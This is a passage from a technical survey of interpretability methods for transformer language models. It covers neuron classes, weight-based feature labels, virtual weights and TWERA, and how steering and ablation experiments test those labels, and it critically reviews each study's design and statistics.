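An activation label for a suppression neuron could be badly misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A label such as "text about to mention a year" would be accurate but would not reveal that the neuron makes years less likely.

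Some neurons have important effects that do not appear in the token list either. One neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model had the 15th-largest weights of all, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the stream to a standard size. This neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream and the model's prediction becomes less certain. When the researchers fixed the neuron at higher values, uncertainty rose while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron, though in some cases raising its activation reduced uncertainty.

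Other neurons act on attention. Heads often attend almost entirely to a special token at the start of the text. This token contributes very little to a head's output, so attending to it effectively turns the head off. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors would push a head towards that token. They found one in layer 4, and when they removed its contribution to a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the starting token and its output grew.

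### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A neuron's output vector can also be compared with its own input. This is harder in recent models, where most neurons are gated and have two input vectors. For a stream vector $x$, a gated neuron adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values at or just below zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted such neurons into six classes by the cosine similarities between these vectors:

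| | output similar to gate (either sign) | output unrelated to gate |
|---|---|---|
| output similar to $w_{\text{in}}$ | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| output opposite to $w_{\text{in}}$ | depletion | conditional depletion |
| output unrelated to $w_{\text{in}}$ | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of a direction that is already present, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. The conditional versions do this only when a second direction is also present.

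In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons write to a direction they also read. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models in the study have many such neurons in their early-middle layers and shift towards depletion at the end. In the older GPT-2, however, depletion-like neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, so a depth pattern found in one architecture may not hold in another.

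The class boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. Gerstner and Schütze counted vectors as similar when their cosine was beyond ±0.5, a cut-off they chose. The cosines of "orthogonal output" neurons do not cluster around zero, and many of these neurons lean towards enrichment or depletion. A class name can also misdescribe what a neuron does in a particular context. By its weights, one depletion neuron in OLMo-7B removes the direction for "again". But when "again" is only weakly present, Swish gives a small negative value, which reverses the sign, and the neuron adds to that direction instead. Gerstner and Schütze did not test the classes by ablation.

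### Four projections of a feature

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extended this approach from neurons to SAE features and checked most of it by intervention. They used SAEs for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For feature $i$ in layer $L$, they computed four projections:

$$\ell_E^{(i)} = W_E\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} \qquad\qquad \ell_U^{(i)} = W_U\, \text{Norm}\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)$$

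$$q_i^{(h)} = W_Q^{(h)}\, \text{Norm}\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big) \qquad\qquad k_i^{(h)} = W_K^{(h)}\, \text{Norm}\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)$$

The projection $\ell_E$ compares the encoder vector with every token's embedding to indicate which input tokens are likely to activate the feature. The projection $\ell_U$ is essentially the quick output label described earlier, which lists the tokens the feature promotes.

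The other two projections concern attention head $h$ in layer $L+1$. A head computes a query vector and a key vector at each token position. The better a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more the head attends from the later position to the earlier one. So $q_i$ shows how an active feature changes what its own position attends to, and $k_i$ shows how it changes the attention its position receives from later ones.

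### Features tied to particular tokens

To find features with a clear token meaning, Liu and Deng took each feature's ten highest-scoring tokens and measured how similar they were in spelling and in embedding. They also measured how concentrated the scores were on a few tokens. A feature had to pass a cut-off on all three measures. For the output side, each cut-off was the median at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

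On average across layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama passed on the output side. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Raising the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the Gemma-2-9B figure from 50.5% to 10.0%. The pattern across layers changes much less. The output-side profile under the original cut-offs has a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the profile under any of the alternative cut-offs.

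In Gemma, that share is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the end. In Llama, the output-side share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer, while the input-side share starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model.

This is probably because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama has separate ones. In Gemma, the direction that represents an input token also raises that token's logit, so an early feature can score well on the output side just because it represents the current word. In Llama, recognising a word and predicting it look different in the weights.

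When a language model was given only a feature's top five tokens, its labels for whether they had one coherent meaning usually matched the classification (Cohen's κ averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the test included only features that passed all three cut-offs or failed all three, so it left out the borderline cases.

The ablation test is more informative about causal role. In eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama, Liu and Deng sampled 100 features that had passed on the output side. They ran the model on the text that activates each feature most, set the feature to zero at its peak and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They also ablated a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length and had failed all three cut-offs. The token-aligned feature had the larger effect in 88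 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Median effects ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for the token-aligned features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

Two aspects of the design favour the token-aligned features:

- The outcome was the logit of the token-aligned feature's own top token, which nobody would expect the control to affect much. A fairer measure is the change in the whole output distribution, and the gap was large there too: the median divergence was 0.02 to 0.38 for token-aligned features and at most 0.005 for controls.
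- The matching covered the length of the decoder vector but not the activation. The token-aligned feature was at the peak of its strongest example, while the control only had to be active. Some of the difference may therefore come from removing a larger vector.

Ablation removes what a feature writes, so it cannot test what activates the feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable test, WeightLens, which works on transcoder features. It collects candidate tokens from the embedding projection and from earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to the feature. It then runs each candidate through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

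At least one part of this procedure therefore requires running the model, but the procedure needs no dataset or labelling model. It produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The descriptions matched or beat ordinary activation labels on clarity but did worse on whether the feature is active *only* on the text described, probably because many features also depend on context. Features without a confirmed description also tended to have poor activation labels.

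### Features that direct attention

For the attention projections, Liu and Deng simulated a competition among all the features in a dictionary. With feature $i$ supplying the query and feature $j$ the key, the score in head $h$ is

$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. The softmax function then turns each query's scores into shares $a_{ij}^{(h)}$ that add up to one. The shares define two roles:

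- **Query specialist:** in at least one head, the feature's ten largest outgoing shares add up to more than 0.95. Nearly all its attention goes to a few keys.
- **Key hub:** in at least one head, the ten largest shares that the feature receives average more than 0.25. A single devoted query isn't enough, since a share of 0.95 from one query and almost nothing from nine others averages only about 0.1.

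Liu and Deng also report how many features qualify under looser cut-offs:

| | query specialists, cut-off 0.95 | cut-off 0.25 | key hubs, cut-off 0.25 | cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 69.0% | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 79.7% | 6.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

Query specialists are so common in Gemma partly because a feature needs to qualify in only one head. Llama's figures may be lower partly because its dictionary is twice the size of Gemma-2-9B's. Each key has more competitors, and several features may share a role that one would fill in a smaller dictionary.

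In both model families, the raw attention scores are largest in magnitude in the middle layers. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. This matches the model's design, which alternates layers that attend only to nearby text with layers that attend to all of it. Llama's layers do not alternate this way, and its counts do not oscillate.

Token-aligned features in Gemma tend to have weaker attention scores than other features, although the two groups overlap a great deal. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise input tokens can instead have the stronger scores. So a feature can both be tied to a token and direct attention.

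The ablation tests again used control features that were active at the same position and had decoder vectors of similar length. In 93 to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing its control did. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers. For key hubs, the tests measured the average attention from later positions to the feature's position. Removing the hub had the larger effect in 88 to 98% of pairs, with median ratios from 9 to 37.

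These ratios are large partly because the controls had almost no effect. Removing a hub typically changed the average attention from later positions by only about 0.001. The comparison also used the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't establish whether attention fell, which the definition of a hub implies it should. The tests measured only attention in the next layer, so they don't show how often these features affect the model's answer.

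Even so, the weights reveal a kind of role that token-based labels miss. In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, suppose a feature is active on the second "Aunt" and its only role is to make a head attend to the earlier "Sally". Its activation label might be "family titles". Its output label would be a list of unrelated tokens, because the feature doesn't promote "Sally" itself; the head copies the name from the earlier position. Removing the feature could still change the answer, an effect that an attribution graph would also miss.

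The attention projections make such a feature visible, but only approximately:

- They cover only the next layer. A feature whose output matters to a head five layers later would not count as a specialist.
- They simulate competition among all 16,384 or 32,768 features in the dictionary. On real text, Liu and Deng note, perhaps a few hundred are active.
- They normalise each decoder vector separately, whereas the model normalises the whole stream. In Gemma-2-9B, leaving out normalisation altogether hardly changed the ranking of features, with average rank correlations of 0.88 or more in every layer sampled. But this check did not compare either version with the normalisation in a real run.

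### Virtual weights between two features

Tokens and attention heads are only some of a feature's neighbours. Most of its connection profile consists of virtual weights to other features, which are products of one feature's decoder vector and another's encoder vector. Suppose the residual stream had just three numbers, and a "Texas" feature and a later "say Austin" feature had these vectors:

$$f_{\text{dec}}^{\text{Texas}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) \qquad f_{\text{enc}}^{\text{say Austin}} = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$$

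The virtual weight is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.2 = 1.0$. If "Texas" has an activation of 3, it adds 3.0 to the input of "say Austin" at the same token. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so one sums its decoder vectors for the layers that precede the target feature's read point before computing the virtual weight.

A later feature for Korean verb endings might have the encoder vector $(0.5,\ 1,\ -0.8)$. Its virtual weight from "Texas" would be $0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1$. This is larger than the weight from "Texas" to "say Austin", so the weights alone would make "Texas" look more relevant to Korean verbs than to Austin.

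Such accidents are unavoidable in real dictionaries, which have many more features than the stream has numbers. The features' vectors must therefore overlap, and nearly every feature has some connection to nearly every later one. Researchers call the connections that do nothing useful "interference weights".

An interference weight can be large and still harmless if the two features it connects are never active together. The weight from "Texas" to Korean verb endings would matter only if "Texas" were active at a token where the Korean feature was close to activating. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link with games.

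Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using networks small enough for the correct connections to be known. In the simplest network, 100 features had to pass through 20 dimensions and come out unchanged, so each feature should have connected only to itself. Training also produced many connections between different features, which were the interference weights. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests testing a connection in a real dictionary by checking whether it reappears after retraining. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them.

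Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the output, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the model's loss. The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", and slightly harmful.

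Size was sometimes a useful guide. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to the expected pieces of Chinese characters. Overall, though, effectiveness was a much better guide. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.4.

Interference also affects the profile comparisons described earlier. A feature's raw outgoing profile is its decoder vector multiplied by the encoder vectors of all later features. Features in the same layer share those later features, so two with similar decoder vectors will always have similar outgoing profiles, including the interference. Clustering raw profiles is therefore close to clustering the decoder vectors.

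### Correcting for interference with TWERA

To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues combined virtual weights with data on which features are active together. Let $V_{ij}$ be the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their activations at the same token. One option is the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

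$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\; V_{ij}$$

This is the average contribution of $i$ to $j$ over a large body of text, counting only tokens where $j$ is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the researchers preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens where $j$ is strongly active. They called it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

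$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Suppose "say Austin" is active on five of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 2 each time, and "Texas" is also active on four of those five, with an activation of 3. Then $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ is $4 \times 2 \times 3 / 1000 = 0.024$ and $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ is $5 \times 2 / 1000 = 0.01$. Multiplying their ratio, 2.4, by the virtual weight of 1.0 gives a TWERA of 2.4. If "Texas" and the Korean feature are never active together, their TWERA is zero, even though their virtual weight is larger.

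For the game-name feature, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. In the one-layer transformer, Turner and colleagues found that a modified form of expected attribution gave scores similar to those from their effectiveness measure. In a small test on look-alike features, Anthropic examined whether TWERA connections help predict the effects of steering.

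One problem with TWERA, Ameisen and colleagues report, is that it gives high values to many connections with extremely small virtual weights, so it does more than filter out interference. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a value of zero, however important it is.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that TWERA also depends on the text used to compute it. Two features that are active on the same text tend to have similar TWERA profiles even if their virtual weights differ, so clusters built from TWERA may partly reproduce the groups that activation labels would give.

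Another way to limit interference is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 two-number addition problems and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. Features for a particular number being added fed into "lookup table" features, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and these fed into features for the sum. This approach requires choosing the domain in advance, so it is better suited to explaining a known task than to searching a whole dictionary for unknown roles.

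Virtual weights and TWERA also cover only direct connections at a single token. They leave out paths that run through other features or through attention between positions. If "Texas" is active at "Dallas" and "say Austin" only at the end of the sentence, the two are never active at the same token. TWERA is then zero, even if an attention head carries the output of "Texas" directly to "say Austin".

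## What happens when a feature is removed or amplified

Researchers can form a hypothesis about a feature's effect from the model's weights, then test it by removing or amplifying the feature while the model runs. The same experiments test labels based on what activates a feature. If amplifying a feature labeled "birds" makes the model write about birds, the label describes what the feature does as well as what activates it. Several groups have now steered or ablated hundreds or thousands of features, enough to estimate how often labels fail this test.

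### Matching labels to steered text

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) scored labels for thousands of SAE features and neurons on two tests.

- **Input side:** A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher on the sentences meant to activate it.
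- **Output side:** The researchers hold the feature at a fixed value while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. A judge, also a language model, reads the label and picks which of the three sets of text it matches. Guessing succeeds one time in three.

Some features must be changed much more than others to have the same effect on the model's output, so the researchers raised each feature, and separately lowered it, until the next-token probabilities had moved a set distance from normal (a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5).

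The researchers compared activation labels with two kinds of output label. "Vocabulary projection" is the quick method described earlier. For "token change", they amplified the feature on 32 random snippets and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. They also combined the three sources, either by having the labelling model write one label from all the raw data or by joining the three finished labels.

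The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, with the input side before the slash and the output side after it. The margins of error are about 1 to 3 points.

| | Gemma-2-2B SAEs, residual stream | Gemma-2-2B SAEs, MLP | Llama-3.1-8B SAEs, residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
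| token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| one label from all the data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

For Gemma's MLP features, activation labels did hardly better than guessing on the output side. This is good evidence that they often miss causal effects. But the problem was not universal. For Llama's residual-stream features, activation labels did as well as token change and better than vocabulary projection. (Input-side scores can fall below 50% because a label also fails if none of the ten sentences activates the feature.)

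Combined labels usually did best because the sources contain different information. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. In a manual comparison of 100 Gemma features, the activation and projection labels were similar for 41% of features and complementary for 23%. For another 23%, the projection label was a more general version of the activation label, and for 13% there was no clear relation. All the labels had already passed both tests, so unrelated labels may well be more common in a whole dictionary.

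Labels written from all the data scored higher on the input side, while joined labels scored higher on the output side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that short descriptions are easier to match with generated text. A joined label also gives the judge three chances to find a match. Combining methods did not always help. For Llama's neurons, vocabulary projection alone had the highest output-side score, though by only about a point.

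Output labels can help find what activates a feature. Some features look "dead" because nothing in a large dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 such features in Gemma-2-2B, using the features' output-side tokens and labels. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one other token.

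### Input features and output features

Even a good output label doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures whether steering makes the model produce a token from the list. The researchers run the model on "In my experience," and add ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then compute

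$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest in the model's output, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that steering gives to the most favoured token on the list.

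Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Very few features scored high on both.

Two features from the smaller model illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81. Steering it made the model complete "She saw a" as a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

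The rare features with high scores on both often behaved more like the "primary" feature. Amplifying one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses". It seems that these features still represent a word the model has just read, so amplifying them promotes whatever usually follows that word.

A low output score means only that steering did not promote the tokens in the feature's output label. A feature that directs attention or acts through later features could score zero and still be essential to an answer. This may be why so many features in the middle layers scored low on both measures.

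Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how often the listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Part of the gain came because this selection favoured later layers, where the unfiltered average was already about 0.8. The comparison is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both use the same list of tokens.

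AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is a more independent test. A judge rates whether the steered text contains the target concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B at two layers:

| | layer 20 | layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
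| asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores. Compared with the researchers' own rerun, though, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The average after selection also seems to leave out concepts whose features scored too low, whereas the prompting figures cover all concepts.

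*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations most closely matched a behaviour was not the best way to steer towards it.

### Predicting which look-alike will steer

These experiments compare activation labels with output labels, so they don't show whether a feature's connections to later features add information beyond those labels. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, tested this on groups of features whose activation labels and output labels both look alike, such as the two "green" features. For each feature, they listed the later features with the strongest TWERA connections, which combine virtual weights with data on which features are active together.

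The two "green" features have different connections. The one that had no effect on the answer about grass connects to features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes programmers use for colours. The other connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green". If the hex interpretation is right, the first feature should matter when the answer is a hex code. To test this, the researchers asked the model "What is the hex value of green?" Inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

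They then collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar labels, but only one changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. For example, one group came from the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" Its three features all looked related to blue, but their connections suggested that one was about colours in general, one about red, green and blue as a set, and one about naming blue. Only inhibiting the last changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

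Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. The researchers varied the order of the features so that the correct one appeared in every position twice, which gave six to ten rankings per group. If the correct feature comes in at rank $r$ among $n$ candidates, its normalised rank is

$$\frac{r - 1}{n - 1}$$

which is 0 for first place and 1 for last. A random ranking puts the correct feature at rank $(n+1)/2$ on average, so chance is 0.5 whatever the size of the group. The results were:

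| information about each feature | average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| top activating texts | 0.457 |
| activating texts and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

Adding the downstream features helped more than adding the output tokens, which barely helped. The best normalised rank, 0.355, is still modest. It corresponds to an average position of 2.4 in a group of five, compared with 2.8 for activating texts alone and 3 for guessing.

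These differences are also uncertain because there are only ten groups. The normalised rank from a single random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.41, depending on group size. If Opus ranked each group much the same way every time, the average over ten groups would have a standard error of about 0.12, and the best result would be about 1.2 standard errors better than chance. Comparisons between rows may be more reliable because the same groups appear in every row, but Goel and colleagues report only the averages.

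The researchers also chose the groups by hand, picking features whose labels looked alike. Activation labels were therefore bound to do poorly, and the score of 0.457 doesn't measure how often they mislead across a whole dictionary. If the researchers had already seen the connections when they chose the groups, their choice could also have favoured the connections.

The test also used labels together with connections. The downstream features presumably came with descriptions, since Opus could not have interpreted a list of feature numbers. The result suggests that the labels of a feature's neighbours can help when its own label is ambiguous. This is some support for the claim that connections improve predictions of causal effects, but it is not evidence that clustering them would reveal unknown mechanisms.

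### When steering leaves the model's normal range

One objection to all these experiments is that strong steering may put a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. The output would then show how the model behaves in those states, which may reveal little about what the feature normally does.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported the effects of steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed close to normal for steering factors between −5 and 5, and fell sharply beyond that range. Even within that range, some effects did not match the features' labels. A feature that activates on discussions of gender bias also raised a score for age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature changed how often the model chose anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.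 Anthropic's researchers noted that adding a constant to the residual stream may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

Steering one feature can also move the stream along others. If two features' decoder vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also moves the stream 4 units along the other. For each of a set of features related to refusals, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026, *Look Before You Steer*) measured the smallest push that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally needed a smaller push. At layer 20, the rank correlation was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. Khan and colleagues think that neighbouring features with similar effects add to the push, although they did not test this directly. If they are right, an effect attributed to one feature may partly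 come from its neighbours. They also discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 because the text had broken down.

One remedy is to limit how much steering changes the output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. When they doubled the limit for a sample of 800 features, the results were similar but the text became more garbled, so they kept the lower limit.

Another remedy is to steer at many strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that a typical steering experiment fills only one cell of a larger table. Each row of their "steering grid" is something to steer (one feature, several features together, or random directions), and each column is a strength. They tested Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, and repeated some of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

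One Qwen feature had an activation label about AI disclaimers, such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The researchers asked the model questions about its identity and counted the answers with a disclaimer:

| strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature reduced disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply caused them. At +500, the model often began to write in a contemplative, philosophical style, but much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed the researchers' check for repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

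A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that "AI disclaimer" describes where the feature activates but not everything its direction does. That is fair, but strong negative steering goes beyond removing the feature and pushes in the opposite direction, which may be unrelated to the feature's normal role. They also screened the 50 Qwen features most closely associated with introspective answers and found no other clear cases of one coherent style replacing another.

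Researchers have found that common checks for broken text are too lenient. These checks flag very short answers and repeated words, but they flagged nothing in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Some published steering successes may therefore include text that was already breaking down.

The hex-code experiment is harder to explain as general damage, because inhibiting the same feature changed the answer about hex codes to another valid code without changing the answer about grass. Goel and colleagues do not report how inhibiting the other "green" feature affected the hex answer, so the comparison is incomplete.

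### Removing features tied to one token

Ablation avoids some of these problems because zero is a normal value for a feature. It is a narrower test than steering because it only shows whether a feature contributes on text where it is already active.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that seem to represent a single token, because it is clear what such a feature should affect. For the ablation experiments, they selected features whose decoder vectors were much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. They ran 4,096 passages through each model, removed the feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they also removed random features with similar average activations.

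The experiment covered every layer of seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in all. In 178 of these, removing single-token features lowered the target logit significantly more than removing the controls did. The weakest results came from one set of SAEs for Gemma-3-1B, where only 9 of 26 layers showed a significant difference.

"Causally necessary" is a strong description of these effects, many of which were small. Removing a feature for a content noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.52. The token's logit is also a little odd as an outcome for early layers, where a single-token feature is probably active on the token itself. Removing the feature there tests whether the model becomes less likely to repeat the word, not whether the model can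 still use the word's meaning.

Features in late layers had larger direct effects. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's public SAEs, the average drop was 0.26 logits in the last quarter of the layers and 0.02 in the first quarter. Ablations in early layers instead caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. Some of this is expected, because in a 26-layer model the first quarter has roughly seven times as many layers after it as the last quarter. Still, a test that measures only the final output could easily underrate early features.

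### When removing a feature changes nothing

An ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. The feature may have a substitute, as each "Texas" feature did in the earlier example. Even without a substitute, the answer may stay the same if it was much more likely than every alternative.

Removing a feature can change a model's logits without changing its answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives an example in which GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE on this task and found features that were active when a particular name was the answer. Removing one reduced that name's lead over the other name by about 0.7 logits and hardly affected sentences with other answers. The average lead was 3.7 logits, so the model usually still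 chose correctly, and recording only its answers would have missed the effect.

When Munigety also removed 15 of these features together, the average lead fell only to 3.3, and the model was still right 98% of the time. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the features were for different names. On a sentence whose answer is "Mary", removing the features for "Tom" and "Jane" should make little difference. A better test of redundancy would remove all the features that support the same name.

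Among ten features in the same experiment, those that responded more selectively to their names tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). With so few features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

To look for redundancy, Cho and colleagues checked whether the token was still easy to read from the residual stream after an ablation. They applied the unembedding at the same layer and compared the token's rank before and after. With LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of features. With Google's SAEs for the two Gemma-2 models, it did so for 62 to 71%. They interpret the LlamaScope result as redundancy, meaning that other features still represent the token.

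Because the measurement is at the same layer, later parts of the model cannot have compensated for the ablation. The token may remain readable simply because the ablation removed only a small part of the signal. The LlamaScope results also come from different models than the Gemma ones, so the gap could be due to the model as well as the SAE. A comparison of two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models still found differences in causal effects, but it tested other types of SAE.

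The most direct test for redundancy is to remove several features together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried a version of this on Qwen with three features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed any one of these at a strength of −500, Qwen could still do ordinary tasks. When they suppressed all three at that strength, it sometimes produced text with the right structure but no real content, such as a tomato soup recipe with "Vc. 100+" in place of the quantities.

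To check that this wasn't just the effect of a larger push, they compared it with other interventions of similar overall size:

| intervention | outputs with placeholder text |
|---|---|
| all three features | 7 of 72 |
| the philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

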